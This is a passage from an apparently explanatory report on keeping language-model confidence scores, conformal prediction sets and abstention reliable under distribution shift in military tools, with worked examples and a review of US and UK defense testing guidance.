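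On a third task, predicting whether people would click on an advertisement, the researchers simulated change over time by replacing some of the categories that described each advertisement with random ones. On this shifted data, the model had a worse Brier score with temperature scaling than without it. The researchers also found that better calibration on an ordinary test did not usually carry over to shifted data. A vendor's calibration results on a standard benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform after deployment.

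These were small classifiers from 2019, but tests on language models show similar problems. When Jin and colleagues tested a Mistral model on questions unlike the fitting data, temperature scaling only partly reduced its overconfidence, and its high-confidence answers were still right less often than their scores implied. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after they reason. On two of three unfamiliar question sets, this gave models with 7 and 30 billion parameters a lower calibration error than the best single-confidence method, but calibration was still imperfect at both sizes.

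Language is another likely source of shift for a military tool. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted corrections on mathematics questions in one group of languages, such as the Romance languages, and tested them on questions in others. Its method had an average calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that used token probabilities as an input did well on familiar data but worse than the raw probabilities on mathematics questions from a different source. A team that calibrates on English reports should therefore compare its corrected scores with the uncorrected ones before using either on reports in another language.

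### Prediction sets on unfamiliar subjects

The earlier exam tests by Kumar and colleagues showed that coverage can fall when the calibration and test subjects differ. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this far more widely in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, using 17 exam subjects and 16 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon, Qwen and Mistral. For each model, they set a LAC threshold on one subject and measured coverage on another, repeating this for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Each question had six options, and the target coverage was 90%.

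Every model had subject pairs with coverage well below 90%. For several models the median was also below 90%, so standard conformal prediction fell short in more than half of the pairs. Lin and colleagues found the same problem with APS scores. Their remedy, which gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, raised the median coverage for every model.

Other pairs reached or exceeded the target. The effect depends on the direction of the change, because the threshold reflects how hard the calibration subject was. If a model often gives the correct answer a low probability in one subject, the threshold from that subject will be lenient. On an easier subject, the sets will then contain the right answer more often than the target requires but list more options than necessary, so a tool that acts only on single-answer sets will defer more reports. A threshold from the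 easier subject will produce sets too short to meet the target on the harder one.

Calibrating on a single subject is a severe test, and these models are several generations old. A newer model or a calibration set that mixes many subjects might lose less coverage. The closest military parallel is probably an air defense unit borrowing a tool that a logistics office calibrated. If a tool stays in one office, next month's reports should resemble last month's more closely than a law exam resembles a physics exam, at least until a crisis begins.

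### The same model with different settings

Changing settings can reduce coverage even when the questions and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. Engineers often adjust both settings after calibration. Storing each number in the model in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 lets the model run on cheaper or smaller machines. The temperature, applied to the model's raw token scores, was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2.

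The researchers tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters on four tasks, using LAC and a 90% target. In the main comparison, each model ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5 when in use. They calibrated it once with those settings and once with each of the other 11 configurations. The table gives averages over the eight models, and the last column uses each model's worst configuration.

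| Task | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| Choosing actions on a phone | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On the exam questions, the lowest figure for any single model was 44.3%. The average set also shrank from 7.1 options to 4.0. This would look like an improvement to a user without labels, since shorter sets are easier to work with.

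The earlier temperature-scaling example shows how this can happen. The model gave one report raw scores of 4 for fire, 2 for equipment failure and 1 for theft. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. At 0.5, they are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. Suppose the team calibrates at a temperature of 2 and gets a threshold that includes every type with a probability of at least 0.20. The set for this report is then "fire or equipment failure". If the tool runs at 0.5 instead, the same threshold includes only "fire", and the set is wrong if the generator broke down.

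Changing the settings in the other direction can make the sets too long or leave them empty. If the team calibrates at a setting of 0.5 and the threshold keeps types with a probability of at least 0.01, running the tool at 2 adds theft to the set. But with a very accurate model, calibrating at 0.5 might give a threshold that keeps only types with a probability of at least 0.97. At 2, not even fire reaches 0.97, so the set is empty.

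Both kinds of failure appeared in the audit, sometimes with the same model. When Qwen2.5-7B sorted encyclopedia entries at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, calibrating with other settings gave an average coverage of 94.6%, above the target. Averaged over all four temperatures in use, at the same precision, its coverage was 56.7% with mismatched calibration and 22.0% in the worst case. The worst-case sets averaged 0.22 members, so at least 78% of them were empty. A headquarters would notice that quickly, because empty sets go to analysts. On the same task and measure, Mistral-7B averaged 92.2% with mismatched calibration.

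Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts how bad a mismatch will be. The failures were worst at low temperature, and strong compression could add to them. At an operating temperature of 0.5, coverage on the exam questions averaged 64.8% across all three precisions, almost the same as with 4 bits alone. These averages include calibrations at other temperatures, so they don't show how much coverage a team would lose by changing only the precision.

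The audit matters for any tool that engineers calibrate in a data center and then compress for a vehicle or a forward post. Engineers may see that the compressed model's answers are nearly unchanged and assume its thresholds still work. Conformal sets depend on the exact probabilities, including those of answers the model didn't choose, so an accuracy check can miss the problem. The researchers ran their tests on a workstation with public question sets, and the loss on field hardware could be smaller or larger.

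Platforms that add or replace models, such as GenAI.mil, face a bigger change than the audit tested, because a new model differs in knowledge as well as settings. If the vendor can change the precision or default temperature without telling customers, the team may not know when its thresholds went out of date.

### Errors across a chain of steps

Many newer tools work through a task in several steps, such as finding a report, extracting the unit's name, looking up its equipment and drafting a request for parts. If a task has ten steps, each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

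$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Without independence, the chance that a task passes every step can be anywhere from 50%, if no task fails at more than one step, to 95%, if the same tasks fail at every step. The team can't work out the figure by testing each step separately, even if each test is sound.

For a ten-step chain to be right 95% of the time with independent errors, each step has to be right about 99.5% of the time. By the earlier formula, each step needs 598 answers without an error to show this with 95% confidence. Deferrals also accumulate across steps. If each step independently sends one task in ten to an analyst, only 35% of tasks get through all ten steps without a person.

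A chain can also create its own distribution shift. Suppose the team calibrated the equipment lookup on correct unit names. If the previous step extracts the wrong unit, the lookup may still return the right equipment for that unit with high confidence. The confidence score covers only the lookup, so it can be high even though the request for parts is wrong. Later steps sometimes catch earlier mistakes, though, so the finished result may be right more than 60% of the time.

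To know the error rate, a team therefore has to label finished tasks as well as single steps. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* cites earlier research that found calibration has to cover the whole sequence of steps, and another study that found early signs of uncertainty helped predict the outcome only near the end of a task. If this also holds for defense tools, a confidence threshold will often stop a task only after the tool has done most of the work, and perhaps after it has sent the request.

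## Methods for keeping guarantees under shift

When new queries differ from the calibration set, a team can correct its thresholds in several ways. Each replaces the assumption of exchangeability with a different one, and most produce larger prediction sets or more deferrals.

| Repair | What it assumes | Data it needs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting calibration examples by relevance | The same query still has the same correct answer | A batch of new queries, without labels | Longer sets and a less certain threshold |
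| Adjusting the threshold after each query | Nothing about the queries | A label soon after every query | Unsteady set sizes and only a long-run guarantee |
| Separate guarantees for groups | The team has listed the groups that matter | Labels from every group | Longer sets in hard groups |
| Largest threshold over all settings | The setting in use is among those tested | The calibration set, run with every setting | Longer sets in most settings |
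| Abstention tested on other shifts | New shifts resemble the tested ones | Labels from several kinds of data | More deferrals |

### Weighting the calibration examples

Suppose the headquarters has moved to a port. Only 20 of its 500 calibration reports come from ports, but about 80% of its new reports do. An ordinary conformal threshold would depend mostly on the 480 land reports, even though they are now much less relevant.

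Weighted conformal prediction corrects the balance. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each example by how much more common such queries are now than in the calibration data. A port report gets 0.80/0.04 = 20, and a land report gets 0.20/0.96, or about 0.2. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so 10 and 0.1 work just as well. The threshold is the lowest score at which the examples at or below it hold 90% of the total weight:

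$$\hat{q} = \min\Big\{ q : \sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{n+1})\Big) \Big\}$$

For a new port report, the total weight is 20 × 10 + 480 × 0.1 + 10 = 258. The last term is the new report's own weight, which replaces the "+1" in the ordinary formula. At most 25.8 of the total can lie above the threshold, and the new report accounts for 10 of that. This leaves 15.8, so at most one of the 20 old port reports, which each have weight 10, can score above the threshold.

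With the right weights, the 90% guarantee holds again, provided that a given report is still as likely as before to indicate a fire, an intrusion and so on. Weighting therefore can't restore the guarantee if login failures used to mean a faulty card reader and now mean an intruder. It also needs relevant examples to weight more heavily, so it couldn't help if the calibration set had no port reports.

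The team can estimate the weights without new labels by training a classifier to tell current queries from calibration queries. If the classifier gives a query a probability *p* of being current, its weight is *p*/(1 − *p*).

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, which they predicted from five variables. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the true values without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of test cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

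The price is a less certain threshold. A common rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Most of the team's 500 labels provide very little information about ports. For the port, the weights add up to 248 and their squares to 2,004.8, so the effective sample size is 248²/2,004.8, or about 31. The true coverage of a threshold based on 31 examples has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 499 examples.

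Like the ordinary guarantee, the weighted one holds on average over possible calibration sets. A bound for the team's own set can be very pessimistic if it depends on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a few queries have a weight of 21 and all others about 0.99. Such a bound effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21, whereas the rule of thumb would reduce it by no more than about a quarter.

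Angelopoulos and colleagues show that weighting also works when event types become more or less common but reports of each type stay the same. If equipment failures rise from 10% to 30% of all reports, each past equipment failure gets a weight of 3 and every other report gets 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The team has to estimate the new frequencies, which is difficult without labels, and decide which kind of shift has occurred, because the two kinds require different weights.

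### Weighting text

A report unlike anything in the calibration set can have such a large weight that no finite threshold is high enough. In the port example, this happens when the new report's weight exceeds about 28. The tool then lists all six event types, a set that is valid but doesn't narrow down the event type.

This is a serious problem with text because a classifier can nearly always find some difference between old and new documents. Lin and colleagues, whose tests across exam subjects showed how often ordinary coverage falls short, developed their method for this problem. They convert each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and train the classifier on those numbers. They then replace the new question's weight with the largest weight of any calibration question, so a single strange question cannot make the threshold infinite. All the new questions in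 a batch share one threshold.

The method doesn't fully restore the guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a weighted average of distances between old and new scores. As with the bound of Barber and colleagues, nobody can compute those distances without labels from the new subject. If questions with similar meanings have similar scores, as hoped, the loss of coverage is small.

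In the tests, weighting helped most on the pairs of subjects where ordinary conformal prediction did worst, and it changed little where coverage already reached 90%. The sets grew modestly on average, and some pairs still fell short of 90%. A lower cap on the new question's weight led to more shortfalls, while a higher cap made the sets grow quickly for little extra coverage. Changing the classifier or the model that converts text to numbers made little difference.

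The computation can run on a laptop, but the team needs a batch of new queries before it can estimate the weights, so it would need another method on its first morning at the port. Lin and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and compared their method only with ordinary conformal prediction. They also warn that larger prediction sets don't mean the model itself has become more reliable.

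### Adjusting after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift at all. They change the threshold each time a correct answer becomes known. The tool computes the threshold for query *t* from a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which it then updates:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a hit raises the working rate by 0.001, which makes later sets slightly smaller, and a miss lowers it by 0.009, which makes them larger. The rate stays level when one set in ten misses.

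The proof takes only a few lines. Adding up the updates over *T* queries gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working rate can't go far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the tool lists every possible answer, so it can't miss and the rate rises again. Above 1, it returns an empty set, which always misses, so the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

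$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With a starting rate of 0.1, the right side is 0.91/(0.01 × *T*). The observed miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 labeled queries and within 0.91 points after 10,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the queries, so the result holds even against an adversary who changes tactics after seeing what the tool does. But if analysts label 50 queries a day, 10,000 labels take 200 days.

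Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. A larger step reacts faster to a change but makes the sets swing between too long and too short. In one test, they predicted the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. With a fixed threshold, coverage dropped sharply whenever the count reached a new time zone. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90% throughout. It also did well on the volatility of 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Both tasks involve predicting numbers with simple statistical models, and the true value arrives soon after each prediction.

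The guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so coverage in a single week can be much lower. A long run of easy reports pushes the working rate up, so the sets are short when a crisis begins. Suppose the headquarters gets 200 labels a week, or 10,000 in 50 weeks. The same reasoning allows up to 122 misses in one week's 200 sets, which means coverage as low as 39%. Coverage of 91% in the other 49 weeks would bring the 50-week average back to 90%.

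A tool could meet the long-run target by listing all six event types for nine queries and none for the tenth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage is also close to the target at a typical single step, but only if conditions change slowly.

### Guarantees for each group

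Setting a separate threshold for each group of queries can keep overall coverage steady when the mix of groups changes. In the earlier example, overall coverage fell when drone crashes became more common, because the sets for those crashes rarely contained the right type. If separate thresholds gave 90% coverage in each group, overall coverage would be 90% whatever the mix, but the sets for drone crashes would have to be much longer.

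The right threshold depends on which group a report belongs to. The reporting unit and language are known when the report arrives. The event type isn't, but the tool can compare each candidate type's score with a threshold based on past reports of that type.

Small groups are the main difficulty. A 90% threshold requires at least nine examples per group, but dividing 499 reports by every combination of five units, three languages and six event types would create 90 groups averaging between five and six reports each.

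Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania discussed this problem at a 2022 workshop for the Army, summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). His answer, multivalid prediction, aims for the target coverage in every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. A French report from a port unit would count toward both the French group and the port group, and the team wouldn't need a separate threshold for every combination.

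The algorithm Roth presented learns from a sequence of examples and doesn't need a separate calibration set. In each group, the gap between observed and target coverage shrinks toward zero at the best possible statistical rate, whatever order the examples come in. Coverage must also match the target among queries that get the same threshold. This rules out reaching 90% coverage by returning nine full sets and one empty one, because the full sets would have 100% coverage and the empty ones none.

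These guarantees still hold only over the long run, and they take longer to hold for small groups. If one query in 50 comes from a certain unit, 1,000 labels include only about 20 from it. The team must also list the groups in advance, so an unanticipated kind of drone has no guarantee of its own. Roth described the method in general terms, without results from military data.

### One threshold for unknown settings

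Another method suits a tool whose settings, such as numerical precision or temperature, may change without notice. Doula and Mühlhäuser, who measured how much such changes can reduce coverage, propose calibrating the tool separately with every setting it might use and keeping the largest threshold. Raising a threshold can only add answers to a set, so coverage is at least 90% with each of the tested settings. The team can reuse the same labeled questions for each setting, so the additional calibration mainly requires more computation.

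With the 4-bit models at a temperature of 0.5, this raised average coverage on the hard exam questions from 63.9% with mismatched calibration to about 92%. The sets averaged 7.5 options, compared with 7.1 when the researchers calibrated with the correct setting. The increase was small partly because a low temperature already requires a very lenient threshold. At higher temperatures, the same threshold would probably add many more unnecessary answers. The increase in set size also varied by model. When Gemma-2-2B sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, its average set grew from 3.5 to 6.0.

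Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried guessing the current setting from the model's probabilities and using only the thresholds that seemed plausible. This made the sets longer still, at about 8.6 options on the exam questions, because the method has to allow for wrong guesses. A team that controls its own settings can avoid these longer sets by recording the settings and recalibrating after each change.

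The same idea could work for changes in the queries. The headquarters could calibrate separately on land, port and air base reports and use the largest of the three thresholds. Coverage would then be at least 90% for each of those report types, but it might still be lower for a fourth.

### Abstention tested on other shifts

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar precaution to abstention. The system covers language models that choose from a list of options, as the headquarters tool does when it sorts reports. It estimates the chance of an error from several signals, such as the gap between the two most likely options. Its thresholds must pass a binomial test with 90% confidence on ordinary data and on two deliberately different datasets. Familiar queries get the ordinary threshold, and unfamiliar ones get the stricter of the two.

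The researchers tested the system on nine kinds of shifted data, including bank customers' requests, financial news and unbalanced mixes of news topics. They trained each model three times, giving 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered queries.

| Rule for answering | Tests over the limit, 0.6B model | Answer rate, 0.6B model | Tests over the limit, 4B model | Answer rate, 4B model |
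|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has one member | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |
| Top probability above a tested threshold | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for all | 3 of 27 | 32.8% | 2 of 27 | 52.7% |

Using the stricter threshold for every query was the simplest version of the precaution and worked best, with fewer failures than trying to recognize unfamiliar queries. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on other data. The 27 tests also share questions, so they provide less information than 27 independent tests would.

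None of these rules kept every test under the limit, and Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the team hasn't seen. With a stricter target of 5%, the system had too few labels to pass the test, so it answered none of the shifted queries with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. A report of "no violations" therefore means little without the answer rate.

The system performed especially poorly when the researchers removed the correct option from the list. Both models still answered about 60% of the time, even though every remaining option was wrong. For the headquarters tool, one remedy is to add "none of these" as a seventh option and to include in the calibration set reports that fit no event type.

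When labels from a new kind of data arrive, SHIFT-JEV can also retrain the model. It keeps an update only if accuracy on 80 new test questions improves by more than chance would easily explain and accuracy on older data falls by no more than five points. With the smaller model, average accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other training methods. With the larger model, SHIFT-JEV did slightly worse than the others because it rejected a useful update in all three runs. Those updates improved accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points, which was too little to confirm with 80 questions.

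Setting a new threshold after retraining did not always keep the error rate within the limit either. On the original tasks, the smaller model was wrong on 11.6% of the queries it answered, after the researchers had set its threshold on only 160 examples. A buyer that can't retrain its model can still use the same kind of check before accepting a vendor's update.

### Late and missing labels

Most of these repairs need labels from current operations, but in intelligence work those labels may arrive late or never. For example, analysts may learn only months later what a convoy was carrying. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels as an open problem.

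When labels arrive late, a tool can make many extra errors before an adaptive threshold responds. Suppose the error rate among the headquarters tool's 700 daily answers rises from 5% to 15%, and labels take 30 days to arrive. The tool would make 70 extra errors a day, or 2,100 before the first label from after the change arrives. The threshold would then be adjusting to conditions from a month earlier.

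Labels that never arrive can also mislead the team. The team will eventually confirm most fires, but a successful cyber intrusion may remain undetected. A calibration set of confirmed cases would then contain too few of the intrusions that are hardest to recognize.

The labels that analysts produce in their normal work come from deferred queries, so they are also a biased sample. The headquarters tool would be right on 45% of these queries, compared with 80% overall. A conformal threshold based on these labels would be too lenient, making the prediction sets too long. More seriously, errors among the answered queries could triple without any change in the labels the team sees.

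The remedy is to audit a random sample of the answered queries. Suppose analysts check 20 a day, which takes two hours at six minutes each. They should work out their own answer before seeing the tool's, since people tend to follow a prediction even when it is wrong. After ten days the team has 200 labels. It should find about 10 errors if the error rate is 5%, and about 30 if it is 15%. If the team raises an alarm at 17 or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of such samples when the rate is still 5%, and will almost always detect a rise to 15%.

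The team can combine the audit with the labels from deferred queries by weighting them. Each of the 20 audited answers represents 35 of the 700, and each deferred query represents only itself. By the earlier formula, the day's 320 labels have an effective sample size of

$$\frac{(20 \times 35 + 300 \times 1)^2}{20 \times 35^2 + 300 \times 1^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{24{,}800} \approx 40$$

Doubling the audit to 40 answers a day would raise this to about 80, even though it adds only 20 labels. The team can also audit suspected intrusions more often than broken generators, as long as it records each type's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

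### Alarms and fallback

Some changes show up in the queries or the tool's outputs before any labels arrive. Saeed and colleagues tested several alarms on simulated streams of 200 ordinary queries followed by 200 that were partly or wholly shifted. One alarm keeps a running total of how far each query's internal representation lies from familiar ones. When all the later queries came from a new subject or included requests that no option fit, this alarm detected the change in at least 97% of streams, usually within about a dozen queries.

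The same alarm almost never detected that some categories had become more common, and neither did alarms based on confidence, because each query still looked familiar. It worked much better to count how often the model chose each label in the last 50 queries and compare this with the usual frequencies. This check detected the change in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, and detection took about 36 queries. A headquarters could set it up with any model, because it requires only the tool's answers.

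The label count gave false alarms in 6% of unshifted streams with the smaller model and 10% with the larger one, more than the intended 5%. If those streams were also about 400 queries long, a tool that handles 1,000 queries a day would have a false alarm every four to seven days. The team could wait for a second signal or check a few dozen answers before it changes anything.

An alarm of this kind cannot be expected to catch errors that arise when only the meaning of the data changes, as when login failures start to indicate an intruder. Only the audit can reveal those errors, and only if the auditors can find out what actually happened.

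After an alarm, the tool can switch to a stricter threshold, but its error rate may still exceed the limit. On a set of exam questions where the models made many confident mistakes, Saeed and colleagues found that switching reduced the share of streams over the 10% error limit from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. On one set of customer requests, switching increased the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%.

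The safest fallback is for analysts to review every query. Their error rate doesn't depend on the tool's threshold, although they make mistakes too. The headquarters can't keep this up for long, since its five analysts can review about 325 queries a day and it receives 1,000. If the alarm comes mainly from port reports, the team can suspend automatic answers for those and leave the rest running. Otherwise it has to review the most serious reports first and accept a backlog.

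Full review removes the bias in the labels. The tool can keep producing answers that nobody acts on, and the team can compare them with the analysts' conclusions. If there is a backlog, the team should compare a random sample of the queries rather than the most serious reports, which aren't typical.

The team should decide in advance what result would let the tool resume. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10% would require at most 12 errors in 200 queries that the tool would have answered. If its true error rate had returned to 5%, the tool would pass this test about 80% of the time.

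## What defense organizations ask for and have tested

Before the headquarters tool can resume automatic answers, someone has to decide what error rate is acceptable. Official guidance doesn't settle this. The Pentagon's test frameworks for AI are voluntary, and under the UK's main directive, whoever is responsible for the risk decides. Defense organizations have published a lot about how to test AI, but almost nothing about how often their language-model tools are wrong or how well the tools' confidence matches their accuracy.

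### US guidance

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) released four frameworks for testing AI. They cover the model by itself, its integration with other systems, its fit with the people who use it, and its performance in operations. They include questions about whether a model's uncertainty is properly calibrated and whether the test data match operations. The frameworks aren't binding, so a program can skip both questions. CDAO presented them as a first step and planned more detailed guidance.

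"Properly calibrated" needs a definition before anyone can test it. A limit on calibration error would be a poor definition, because a tool that put 65% on every answer would pass if 65% of its answers were correct. Conversely, a tool with a calibration error of ten percentage points might be safe if its scores were wrong only far from the threshold. A limit on the error rate among the questions the tool answers itself is closer to what a commander needs to know.

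The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, lists "calibrated trust" among the areas to test. Users have calibrated trust if they rely on a tool about as much as its accuracy warrants. The experiment with clinicians suggests that a tool's good scores don't guarantee calibrated trust, so testing for it requires real users.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more authority than the frameworks. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Each program would probably still have to choose its own error rate, because a single rate is unlikely to suit everything from a document sorter to an autonomous vehicle.

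In December 2024, CDAO also launched a generative AI toolkit that gives project leaders specific assessments and tools for following an earlier memo (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). It is a version of a broader toolkit, which Tradewind AI's page *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit* describes as a "self-evaluation resource". The page uses the abbreviation for the Department of War, the name the Pentagon adopted in 2025, so it is probably current. Self-evaluation can catch problems early, but a team that grades its own tool may be tempted to test it on easy queries.

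### The UK directive

All UK Ministry of Defence staff must apply the ministry's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) throughout the life of an AI system. They may tailor requirements that a particular system can't meet, but they must then assess and manage the added risk.

The directive appears to still be in force. The UK Ministry of Defence has since called it the principal policy framework for adopting AI. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying it. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to the undated web page *Supporting Resources*.

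Part 1 sets no numerical limit for calibration error, set coverage or abstention, and expressly declines to provide a scale of dependability. Instead, confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and risk owners judge whether the evidence is good enough. Teams must define performance targets for the setting where they will use the system, and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that suits the risk of failure.

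For a binomial test, this means choosing both an error limit and a confidence level. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 answers without an error at 95% confidence, 459 at 99% and 688 at 99.9%. A team that sorts routine maintenance reports could reasonably accept 95% confidence, while one that screens for cyber intrusions might want 99% or 99.9%.

When a tool replaces or assists people, the team must also consider the performance targets that already apply to the work. The directive suggests a principle called "Globally At Least Equivalent", which means roughly that the new arrangement should be no worse overall than the old one. The headquarters could fail this test even with a good tool, because in the earlier example the tool and the analysts together made slightly more errors than analysts working without it. Testing only the tool would miss this. The directive doesn't explain whether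 a tool may do worse on intrusions if it does better on broken generators.

The directive requires teams to monitor performance ("must") but only recommends that models provide measures of uncertainty that the people involved can understand ("should"). It doesn't specifically require those measures to be calibrated, so a tool that displays 0.90 on answers that are right 75% of the time could arguably comply, as long as users understood what the number was supposed to mean.

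The directive also does not explicitly require abstention, though two of its provisions come close. Teams must show that a system behaves safely when it receives inputs outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions they designed it for. Withholding an answer would be a natural way to do that. But a confidence threshold may not be enough, since the models that Saeed and colleagues tested often answered even when no option was correct.

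The other provision is that a subject matter expert should make additional checks when AI supports important or risky decisions. For the headquarters tool, this could mean having an analyst review every suspected intrusion, whatever the score.

### Test data under the directive

Teams must keep training, test and verification data separate, and an independent team uses the verification data to check the model. The same separation makes sense for corrections added later to a commercial model, even though the buyer doesn't train the model itself. The buyer can fit the temperature on one set of reports and set the threshold on a second, while other people hold a third set and use it to measure the result.

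The directive also recommends verification data that include edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the system's design. This is good for finding failures but can distort an error rate. Suppose the headquarters tool gets 4% of its ordinary answers wrong and 24% of its answers to edge cases, which make up 5% of the queries it answers in normal use. Its operational error rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 0.24 = 0.05$$

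If half of the answered queries in the test are edge cases, the measured rate is 14%. The team should report the two groups separately and weight them by how common they are in operations. The same applies to conformal calibration. An unweighted set full of edge cases isn't exchangeable with ordinary queries, and it will usually make the prediction sets larger than necessary.

For similar reasons, the directive's advice on balance needs an adjustment when applied to a calibration set. A model may need extra examples of rare event types to learn to recognize them. In a calibration set, those extra examples change how often each type appears, so the team needs to record the true frequencies and weight the examples to match.

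### Changes and suppliers under the directive

Several of the directive's requirements apply to the failures described earlier. When a team demonstrates performance on one system and uses the AI on another, it must analyze the differences between the systems, including their hardware. Teams must show that performance is still satisfactory after substantive modifications, and test old as well as new behavior after an update. They must also monitor the AI's performance and its operating environment. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

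The examples of substantive changes are processors and operating systems. The list is explicitly incomplete, but a team could easily overlook a change in temperature or numerical precision because neither alters the hardware. The audit by Doula and Mühlhäuser found a loss of coverage, which is a strong reason to count both changes as substantive.

The directive is harder to satisfy with purchased models. Externally acquired AI must meet the same level of confidence as the ministry's own, and teams must document the provenance of all training and testing data. A buyer of a closed language model usually cannot do that for the training data. The directive states that commercial software is harder to assure and that teams should make up for missing evidence with their own assurance work. A buyer can produce a calibration set and an independent test without the vendor's help.

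The directive applies to tools that support decisions, such as tools for developing courses of action, but not to common office software when its output carries little risk. It would probably cover the headquarters tool, but might not cover a general office assistant that an officer uses for the same incident report, even if the answer ends up in the same briefing.

Everyday use is also hard to measure. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) cites a freedom of information request showing that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. These checks may catch many mistakes, but unless staff record what they find, the ministry can't use them to calculate an error rate or notice that it has risen.

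### Research programs

Aaron Roth presented conformal prediction to a US Army audience in September 2022, at a workshop summarized by the National Academies. He said its two main limits are that the guarantee holds only on average and that new data must come from the same distribution as the old.

Aaron Luttman, one of the workshop's planners, asked whether the narrower prediction intervals from Roth's multivalid method would make a substantive difference in practice. Roth replied that they led to different decisions in some real cases. The summary does not describe a military trial of the method. It records the views of individual speakers, not recommendations by the Army or the National Academies.

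Another speaker at the workshop, Karen Feigh, had studied a different way to help people judge a machine's advice, which was to improve their understanding of the situation on which the automation had based its suggestions. People performed better on the task, trusted the AI less and became better at noticing when it was wrong. The headquarters tool might similarly show the sentence in the report that led to the label "fire", alongside the confidence score. An analyst could then catch some high-confidence errors that no threshold would stop.

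Heather Frase, also at the workshop, argued that AI testers lack the accumulated experience that makes other equipment easier to test. Radar, for example, has had 80 years of gradual changes and performance tests. Frase proposed shared records of AI tests and risk tiers like those for medical devices.

Shared records would help with failures common to many users of the same model, but sharing thresholds is riskier. If 20 offices each contributed 50 labeled queries, they would have 1,000 examples, plenty for a conformal threshold. But the 90% coverage guarantee would apply to a random query from the whole pool. An office with unusually difficult reports could have much lower coverage, and its 50 queries would be too few to measure the shortfall precisely.

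*Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to develop mathematical guarantees of what generative AI can do, when and why. Researchers will test whether such guarantees are possible, and DARPA plans to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Defense Department. The program page reports no results.

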